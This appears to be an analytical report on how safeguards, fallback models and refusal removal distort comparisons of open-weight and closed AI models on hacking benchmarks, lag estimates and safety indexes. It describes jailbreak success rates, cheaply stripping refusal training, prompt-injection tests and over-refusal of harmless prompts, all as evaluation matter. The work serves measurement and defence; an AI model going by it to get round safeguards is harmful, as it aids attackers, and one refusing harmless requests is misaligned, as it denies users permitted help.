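In August 2026, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten two of the strongest American models at finding known software flaws, and Axios repeated the claim. Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives the CyberGym scores as 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The page describes GLM-5.3's setup, including a single attempt at each of 1,507 tasks with no time limit. It doesn't say who tested the other two models on CyberGym or, apart from the label on Fable 5, which safeguards were active.

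Other figures cast doubt on that label, which implies that Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when its classifiers blocked requests outright, so with fallback switched on it should score about as well as Opus 4.8. But Z.AI's table gives Opus 4.8 40.0% on ExploitBench and Fable 5 78.0%, the same score OpenAI lists for Mythos 5.

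The CyberGym score seems to have the same origin. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 83.8% for Mythos 5, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also attributes that score to Mythos 5 when describing Z.AI's results. Z.AI probably took the score for the version with hacking safeguards lifted and listed it under the public version's name.

If so, the comparison is better evidence of capability than the label suggests, and GLM-5.3 is about level with Mythos 5 on this test. Ordinary Fable 5 customers would get a score closer to Opus 4.8's 78.1%, so GLM-5.3 would lead the public product by about 6 points. If the label is accurate, GLM-5.3 beat a combination of two Claude models by 0.7 points, which doesn't show that it is more capable than Fable 5's weights.

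The source of GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6% on CyberGym is harder to trace. OpenAI ran its own hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and Z.AI's figures for the model on ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, match OpenAI's. But OpenAI's launch post has no CyberGym score. If Z.AI tested the public service, 83.6% is a minimum for what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards on that service block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

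The leads, about 11 and 14 tasks out of 1,507, are too small to establish a ranking anyway. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.3 points if their errors are independent, which is larger than either lead. The 84.5% score was also not a record, since Machine Heart had reported 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

CyberGym also barely separates the leading models, as all eight in Z.AI's table score between 77% and 85%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%, far behind Fable 5 at 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%. On ExploitGym, with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solves 130 of 869 tasks, while Fable 5 solves 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solves 293. Uncertainty about safeguards weakens these two results less, because blocking could only have made the closed models' lead look smaller. Z.AI's table therefore supports the more modest claim that GLM-5.3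 is roughly level with the best closed models at finding known flaws and well behind at exploiting them.

An independent test would be useful because Z.AI overrated GLM-5.2 in its earlier comparison, placing it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On a software benchmark that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6.

### Interference without a refusal

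The range of 42% to 72% in the invented example is reliable only if the evaluator knows which tasks the safeguards affected. If a safeguard interferes without an obvious refusal, either end of the range can be wrong.

A safeguard could let the model answer but make the answer worse. The evaluator would then record an ordinary failure. The closed model in the example failed 28 of the 70 tasks that got through. If safeguards caused ten of those failures, the upper limit would be 82% instead of 72%.

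Careful readers can spot some altered answers, like the harmless DNA sequence that SecureBio's testers received in place of a dangerous one. There is little public evidence that developers secretly weaken answers, so evaluators should check for it before using it to explain a low score. LLM Stats reports that Fable 5 has separate "competitive-use" safeguards that affect an estimated 0.03% of traffic, but a benchmark focused on a subject they cover could trigger them much more often.

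The best check is to run the same tasks on the public version and on one without safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. An evaluator with this access can look for tasks where the public version answers without refusing but does much worse than the version without safeguards.

Passing requests to another model affects the lower end of the range. In the example, the public service solves 54 tasks with an older model's help, but the closed model itself solves only 42 of them. An evaluator who missed the switch would wrongly report 54% as the minimum for the closed model's weights. Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 takes over, and OpenAI lets people retry blocked prompts on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex. But automated tests may read only the final answer, so evaluators need to record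 which model produced each response.

When a hosting company adds its own filter to an open-weight model, an evaluator who tests the model through that host may likewise mistake the filter's refusals for the model's. Such filters are easy to get. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

A filter will usually give the same result each time it sees the same text, while a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. AISI didn't use DeepSeek's own service to test V4-Pro, but a few repeats were enough to get past the refusals, which suggests that they came from the model's training and not from a host's filter.

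Running the refused tasks on the downloaded weights, with the same settings, gives a firmer answer. A score of what the weights can do should use these results. A score for the host's customers should count the tasks as failed even if the downloaded model attempts them, because customers still can't get those answers from the service.

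## Turning scores into months of lag

An 18-point lead is hard to plan around, so evaluators often convert it into time. The usual method is to take the open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open model − first date a closed model scored at least as high

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this rule to Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The 3.4 months describe how old GLM-5.2's level of performance was, not how long an open model would take to reach 60.

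*How far behind are open models?* repeats the calculation at many score levels, usually 5 points apart, on several benchmarks. If nobody tested the first closed model to reach a level, the lag comes out too short, so the analysis drops levels where a missing model would probably change the result.

Safeguards affect the lag differently from the gap. The gap is usually measured against the newest closed model, while the lag depends on the first closed model to reach the open model's level, which is often several months old. If GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6, the classifiers on Fable 5 don't affect its lag. But if safeguards lowered the scores of older closed models, the open model will seem to match a newer model than it really does, and the lag will be too short. This problem grows as open models approach the frontier, because they then match recent closed models, which have strict classifiers.

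### The UK institute's four to seven months

In its July 2026 study, AISI matched each open model with the closed models that performed most like it. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the simulated company network, where AISI averaged the results of ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

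The headline figure of four to seven months is the range across those three comparisons, not a statistical margin of error. A fourth comparison fits less well: on the network, V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. Closed models had therefore reached V4-Pro's level at least seven months earlier, and possibly much earlier. The range describes the leading open model better than it describes open models in general.

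AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few network simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The study covers only hacking, and its setup probably underestimates open models slightly. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The earlier figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so outsiders can't check how similar the two sets of tests were.

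The study says that safeguards hardly impeded the tests of recent open models, but it doesn't state whether the closed models' system-level safeguards were on. AISI and CAISI switched the closed models' safeguards off for their joint assessment of Kimi K3 the same month, so AISI may well have done so here too. If it didn't, and classifiers blocked some of Opus 4.6's attempts, GLM-5.2 actually matched an older model and its lag on the short tasks was longer than four months.

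CAISI's separate tests also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which makes a large error less likely. But they don't settle the question about safeguards. CAISI says it disabled system-level safeguards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it doesn't list Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, the two models that determine GLM-5.2's lag.

### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, using a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

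*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale, similar to chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of success.

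CAISI puts all the models' task results into one table and finds the model abilities and task difficulties that fit it best. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate overall ability, and made a separate fit for hacking.

The method assumes that a task is equally difficult for every model. Safeguards violate that assumption because they can make a task impossible for one model while leaving it ordinary for another. A blocked task lowers a model's θ just as a failed one would. In the invented benchmark, safeguards reduce the closed model's score from 60 to 42, which would be a drop of about 127 points on CAISI's scale.

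CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through the frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1. A model counts as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI also draws a 95% confidence band for the fitted line. The horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines is the lag between the two countries. It is a proxy for the lag between closed and open models only while America's best models are closed and China's best are open.

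The choice of tasks can change the estimated lag by months. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests that developers couldn't have trained for.

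Kimi K3's position on the hacking scale is much less certain than the other models'. UK AISI and CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, while the other models' estimates use more tasks and cover more kinds of hacking. The institutes therefore gave K3 a wider confidence interval, but an interval based on one benchmark can't show how K3 would do at other kinds of hacking.

GLM-5.2's scores suggest that an estimate from ExploitBench alone could be too high or too low. When the scores are converted directly to CAISI's scale, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by about 142 points on ExploitBench but only 64 on CTF-Archive. It trails GPT-5.5 by 161 points on ExploitBench and 227 on CTF-Archive. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once Moonshot had published the weights.

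### Converting the invented example

The tasks in the invented benchmark are all equally hard, so the two models' scores are enough to work out the difference in ability:

difference in scale points = 400 × log₁₀(closed model's odds ÷ open model's odds)

The helpful-only closed model solves 60% of the tasks, so its odds are 60/40, or 1.5. The open model with refusals removed solves 42%, so its odds are 42/58, or about 0.72. The ratio of the two odds is 2.07, which corresponds to a difference of 127 scale points.

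Converting the 127-point gap to time requires a rate of progress. If closed models improve by 400 points a year, the gap equals 3.8 months of progress. The table converts the gaps for the other pairings discussed earlier in the same way.

| Closed model | Open model | Lead in score | Scale points | Open model's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service: 42 | As released: 40 | +2 | 14 | 0.4 months behind |
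| System-level safeguards off: 57 | As released: 40 | +17 | 119 | 3.6 months behind |
| Helpful-only: 60 | Refusals removed: 42 | +18 | 127 | 3.8 months behind |
| Helpful-only: 60 | Trained further: 50 | +10 | 70 | 2.1 months behind |
| Public service: 42 | Trained further: 50 | −8 | −56 | 1.7 months ahead |

With the same two sets of weights, the open model can therefore come out anywhere from 3.8 months behind to 1.7 months ahead. The 1.7-month figure is a forecast of how long the public service would take to reach a score of 50 if its progress continued at the same rate.

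Using one rate for every row also assumes that safeguards lower every closed model's score by the same number of scale points. If developers make their classifiers stricter with each release, the public service improves more slowly than the weights do, and might not improve at all on hacking tasks. The rate has to come from closed models tested in the same configuration as the closed model being compared.

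Scale points suit this conversion better than percentage points because a percentage point reflects a larger difference in ability near the top of a test. A rise from 96% to 98% doubles the odds of success and equals 124 scale points, about as much as a rise from 42% to 60%. With tasks of mixed difficulty, though, applying the formula to average scores tends to understate the difference in ability, because scores on very easy and very hard tasks barely change with ability. CAISI therefore fits every task separately.

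Sampling error is large in months even when it looks tolerable in points. With 100 tasks and independent errors, the 95% interval around the 127-point difference is about plus or minus 98 points, so the 3.8-month lag could be anywhere from 0.9 to 6.7 months. The 0.4-month lag in the first row could be as long as 3.4 months, or the open model could be as much as 2.5 months ahead.

Real indexes have the same problem. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research organisation Epoch AI, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, which was more than eight months older, and the high end is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. Some of that uncertainty probably shifts all the models' scores up or down together, so the lag is known more precisely than this interval suggests, but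 not to within a few weeks.

### Why the lag can shrink while the gap grows

The invented rate of 400 points a year is slower than recent progress seems to have been. In its May evaluation, CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, as its match with V4 Pro implies, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between the two OpenAI models, or about 650 points a year. At this rate, the same 127-point difference in the invented example would be a lag of 2.3 months instead of 3.8.

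Faster progress by closed models can therefore make open models look closer. Suppose the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, and that the best closed model can complete tasks *r* times as long as the best open one. Then:

lag = *d* × log₂ *r*

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI models could handle was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. If a closed model can handle tasks twice as long as an open model can, its lead is eight months at the slower pace but only 4.7 months at the faster one.

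This could explain much of the fall in AISI's lag estimates, whose midpoint dropped from 8 months to 5.5. With a doubling time of eight months, an 8-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks twice as long. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 5.5-month lag means tasks 2.25 times as long. On these rough figures, the closed models' advantage grew slightly while the lag shrank by almost a third. The calculation mixes two kinds of measurement, because AISI's lag study didn't measure task length, but it is a reason not to treat a shorter lag as proof that open models are catching up in capability. The shorter lag still gives defenders less time to prepare.

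Unequal effort can also produce a large apparent lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. Giving the larger budget only to the closed model would have added ten months to the lag.

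When capabilities jump suddenly, measuring lag against a straight trend line can give a different result from comparing models' release dates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so the trend line would not have reached its level until about November. An open model that matched it in October would be six months behind the first closed model to reach that level, but one month ahead of the trend line. Both figures would be correct, so anyone publishing a lag needs to state which method they used.

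### Which date starts the clock

Most published estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but the developer has the model before then, and outsiders rarely know for how long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. A lag counted from public release is therefore a minimum for the lag between developers.

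The choice of date matters especially for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not give the general public access to it at launch. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, judge that GLM-5.3 has a similarly strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. If they are right, the lag for this one ability depends on the starting date as follows.

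| What starts the clock | Date | Lag until GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model with the ability exists | Known only to its developer | More than four months |
| Selected defenders can use one | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Four to five months |
| The public can use one, with safeguards | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | Just under three months |
| The public can use one without those safeguards | Had not happened | None: the open model came first |

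To judge which company or country leads, an evaluator should measure lag from when the model first existed, but usually has to settle for the earliest date it is known to have existed. Defenders need lag measured from the date they could first use the model for security work. Fable 5's public release is the wrong starting date for them because the model's classifiers block much of that work.

The last row matters most for misuse. An attacker who can't pass a developer's vetting, steal the weights or get around the safeguards gains the ability only when an open-weight model has it, so calling the open model "months behind" would misrepresent the risk from that attacker.

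The evaluator also has to decide whether the lag ends when the open model launches or when its weights are published. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but, as Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service 11 days before it published the weights. Customers could use either model from the earlier date, but nobody outside the company could remove its refusals until the later one. Removing them probably adds little delay. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the computing cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

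### Estimates since August 2026

Raschka published the most recent figures on 3 December 2026. He used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and measured the lag up to the day the open model's weights were released. The newest estimate for hacking is from October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

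| Open model | What the test covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | General ability | 95 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models tested in September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (December) | General ability | 175 days | Raschka |

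The lag in general ability seems shorter than the lag in hacking, but the estimates use different models and methods. The estimates also don't show the lag steadily narrowing, since Epoch AI's average for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Measuring lag on release day also makes open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are, because the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro replaced it, although GLM-5.3, released between the two, may have shortened the wait for a better open model.

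Models with similar lags can differ greatly in practical value. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, not far from K3's 95. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. An open model three months behind matters more when the closed models of three months ago were already very useful.

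The House committees cite Anthropic's finding on GLM-5.3 and conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag seems to contradict them, but both could be right, because Anthropic's finding concerns one ability, building complete attacks, while Epoch AI combines many hacking tests. Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to overall hacking ability because it is broader and because Epoch AI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't compete with Z.AI. But a defender worried about complete attacks should plan around the shorter lag that Anthropic's finding suggests.

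Safeguards could still distort the newest estimate of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first public closed model to reach that level was Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Raschka's figures imply that the earlier Fable 5 scored at least 323, at most 14 points short. Raschka doesn't state which safeguards were active, but when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 for its main index, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests. If Fable 5 would have reached 337 without safeguards, the lag should be counted from its release on 9 June, which would put K3.1 Pro 148 days behind at release instead of 64.

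## Reporting results with safeguards on

A test without safeguards measures what a model can do, but not how much of that ability its users get or how hard the rest is to get. In the invented benchmark, the closed model solves 60 tasks without safeguards and 42 on its public service, so ordinary customers get 70% of its ability. The open-weight model solves 42 with refusals removed and 40 as released, so its users get 95%. Getting the closed model to solve the other 18 tasks requires bypassing safeguards that the developer can strengthen at any time, while getting the open model to solve the other two only requires downloading a copy that somebody else has modified.

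These percentages don't show whether the safeguards stopped the right requests. If a classifier blocks 30 hacking tasks, the score falls by the same amount whether it has stopped attackers or security staff doing their jobs, so judging the safeguards requires a different kind of test.

### Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

The simplest test is to give a model harmful requests and count the refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes a test of this kind with 400 requests, in which a classifier labels each reply safe or unsafe. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

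Adding harmless requests fixes this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* has 450 prompts, a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes, and scores each model separately on each half.

Reporting how often a model refuses harmless prompts can change how a result looks. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes training Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of NVIDIA's open-weight models, to resist misuse. The model's risk score on dangerous prompts fell from 25.8 to 15.3 (lower is better), but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. A test with only dangerous prompts would not have shown the added refusals. An ordinary capability test might not have shown them either, since the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond didn't drop.

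The extra refusals aren't inevitable, though. The first stage of training lowered the risk score to 20.8 without adding any, and the increase came in the later stages.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines refusals and helpfulness into one number. It covers 56 models and uses five evaluations. Four are based on public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common techniques for getting around them.

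The name is easy to confuse with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies instead of testing models.

The Artificial Analysis score is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusals carry more weight because the harms are serious. If *R* is the first rate, *A* is the second and *w* is the weight on refusals, an ordinary weighted average is:

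score = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*A*

The table applies this to four invented models, with refusals making up two-thirds of the score.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 |
| Overcautious | 95% | 50% | 80 |
| Selective | 80% | 90% | 83 |

The selective model scores highest at this weight, but if refusals made up more than about 73% of the score, the overcautious model would overtake it, and above 82% so would the model that refuses everything. A weighted geometric mean would prevent the second result, because it gives zero to a model that fails either half completely. Readers who care more about one kind of error than the other need to see both rates as well as the combined score.

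The index currently covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This narrow scope makes scoring more reliable, but it also excludes much of the dual-use work that developers find hardest to set rules for, such as exploit development by a professional tester.

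### What the index assumes about users

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. The company says this simulates how "a motivated actor" could use each model.

It is reasonable to assume that a closed model's safeguards will be on, because most people who want to misuse one have to go through the public service and its classifiers, unless they have obtained vetted access under false pretences or stolen the weights.

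The assumption about open models is odder. It is that someone motivated enough to run the weights privately, and so avoid a host's filters, would leave the refusal training in place. A determined attacker would probably use a copy with that training removed, which is no harder to run. The rule therefore makes open models look safer against that attacker than they are. It also makes them look less safe than they are for customers of a hosting company that adds its own filter.

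This rule best describes an employee of a business that runs its own copy of a model and adds no safeguards. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. No provider filters the analyst's exchanges with the model, so the model itself has to distinguish a request to summarise reports of an industrial accident from a request for help causing one.

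Other evaluators do not credit a service's filters to the model. The cloud company Ubicloud excludes any prompt that a provider blocked before it reached the model, and reports those prompts separately. Suppose a provider's filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. The service has refused 90% of the requests, but the model has refused only 75% of those that reached it. The 90% figure is a better guide to what users can get, while the 75% figure is a better measure of the model. However, the requests that pass a filter may be the best disguised, which would make the model look worse than it would on all 100.

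### CAISI's safeguards tests of GLM-5.2

Like Artificial Analysis, CAISI left the closed models' safeguards on when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in July 2026. It used GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus models as the general public gets them, and ran GLM-5.2 and other Chinese open-weight models on its own servers with nothing added. For its capability tests, it had switched off the closed models' classifiers.

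Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how they were phrased. In one test, it refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In the other, it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks. CAISI scored that second test by counting how many messages a model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard stopped it.

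CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious. Averaging the two tests would have hidden this. Reporting only the first test would have hidden it too, because the model would have looked well protected against misuse in hacking.

Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a model that mostly refuses from one that mostly complies, but neither they nor the ten agent tasks are enough to show that a safeguard is reliable.

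In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured compliance and detail here but not accuracy, so a model that readily gave wrong answers would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

CAISI's descriptions of these tests don't mention any harmless questions for comparison, so a low answer rate could come from well-targeted safeguards or from blocking nearly the whole subject, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. The results support the finding that GLM-5.2 gives out more sensitive biology information than its American rivals, but they don't show which model best distinguishes dangerous questions from legitimate ones.

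CAISI had good reason to measure detail as well as compliance, since a jailbroken model may agree to help and then give no useful information. Public jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies, so counting only how often the model complied would have overstated what the jailbreaks achieved.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguards results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them, because the tests relied on prompts alone. Someone with the weights has other options and will presumably take the easiest:

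difficulty of misuse = the smallest of (getting past the refusals with prompts, removing the refusals, finding a copy without them)

Better refusal training raises only the first of these, so it makes little difference once a modified copy is in circulation.

Testing a closed model with its safeguards on also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could get it to do, since the attacker may know a better jailbreak than the evaluator does. But the evaluator hasn't found that jailbreak, and an easy one may not exist, whereas evaluators already know an easier way around an open model's safeguards.

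The argument doesn't apply to safeguards that users want to keep, such as resistance to prompt injection. CAISI tested this resistance by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that a model handled as an agent. None of the 31 publicly available attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the American closed ones.

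### Willingness and ability in the terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 that distinguishes what a model can do from what it will do.

The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt got a single attempt, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The prompts came in three versions, one with a harmful stated purpose, one with a benign purpose such as research, and one with no stated purpose. The organisation judged whether an answer gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time.

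About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but not exploit development. Some of the rise may be intended, because a model that is useful to real researchers has to take their purpose into account. The pilot treated every prompt as harmful, so it couldn't distinguish intended compliance from a failure of the safeguards.

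The pilot also shows why evaluators have to read past the first line of a reply. Models refused fully in 57% of cases, but in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. An automatic keyword search for refusals could have counted both groups, giving a refusal rate of 72%.

Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, so whether a model was open or closed didn't determine its rank. But the pilot also included two open-weight models whose safety training other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Falcon3's result therefore applies to the copy its developer released, and a modified copy could behave very differently. The ranking could also change in a fuller test, because the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified.

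### How hard the rest is to reach

Evaluators can report how hard it is to bypass a closed model's safeguards as a dollar cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in the group's tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

Another measure is the chance that a single attack succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports this for 54 models. For requests about chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 25% of the time against Astra and 69% of the time against Neon.

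A test of open models shows that repeated attempts at the same request aren't really independent. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a safety ranking by Arena, best known for ranking models by users' votes. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models running as agents in an isolated environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied at least once in five tries for 28.8% of requests.

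The least restrictive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, so it must refuse some requests almost every time. To measure how often persistence works, an evaluator should repeat each request instead of extrapolating from a single attempt.

Arena's results raise a further problem with counting refusals by agents. In 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before refusing, so it may have done part of the work even though its final message looks like a refusal. Tests of agents should therefore record the model's actions as well as its messages.

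The ranking covers only open-weight models, so it can't be used to compare them with closed ones. It also uses only requests that a model should refuse. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small ranked safest, complying in 3.6% of runs, but that figure doesn't show how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

### An open model behind a company's own classifier

Safeguards tests usually compare a closed model with all its classifiers to an open model with none. Many businesses will instead download an open-weight model and add their own protections, which is the use Mistral had in mind when it complained about the AI Safety Index.

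Tools for this are becoming easier to get. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that includes a shared list of risks, tests for them and controls. In December, NVIDIA followed with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing a model, adding protections and testing it again, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026). The AI company Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on monitors that look for harmful intent in a model's internal activity. A business that has the weights can install such a monitor itself, while a customer of a closed model depends on the developer to do it.

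Suppose an open model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and answers 95 of 100 harmless ones. A company then adds a classifier that blocks 32 of the 40 harmful requests the model would have answered, along with four of the 95 harmless ones. The whole system now refuses 92 harmful requests and answers 91 harmless ones. An evaluator using the usual method would still report 60 and 95, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that the open model could never be as safe in use as a closed service.

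The evaluator has to test the model and classifier together, because the same disguise may get a harmful request past both. A classifier that stops 80% of harmful requests in general may stop a smaller share of those the model fails to refuse.

The figure of 92 measures that company's system, including its classifier, rather than the model alone. Comparing it with a closed service is fair if the question is what the company's own staff or customers could do. It doesn't apply to an attacker with a private copy of the model, because that copy runs without the classifier. A public evaluator can't test every company's protections, since they all differ, but it could add one widely available classifier to each open model and publish the result as an extra row.

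### What to publish

A table with safeguards-off and safeguards-on scores side by side would let readers find the comparison that suits their decision. Each row also needs enough detail about the test for readers to interpret the scores.

The access column matters because a model's results can depend on how testers access it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 hosted services for six open-weight models and found that 24 scored statistically below a copy Artificial Analysis ran itself. For closed models, the column should show which version the developer supplied. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of GPT-5 collectively had access to it with filters on, with filters off and without refusal training, which is enough to fill in both scores.

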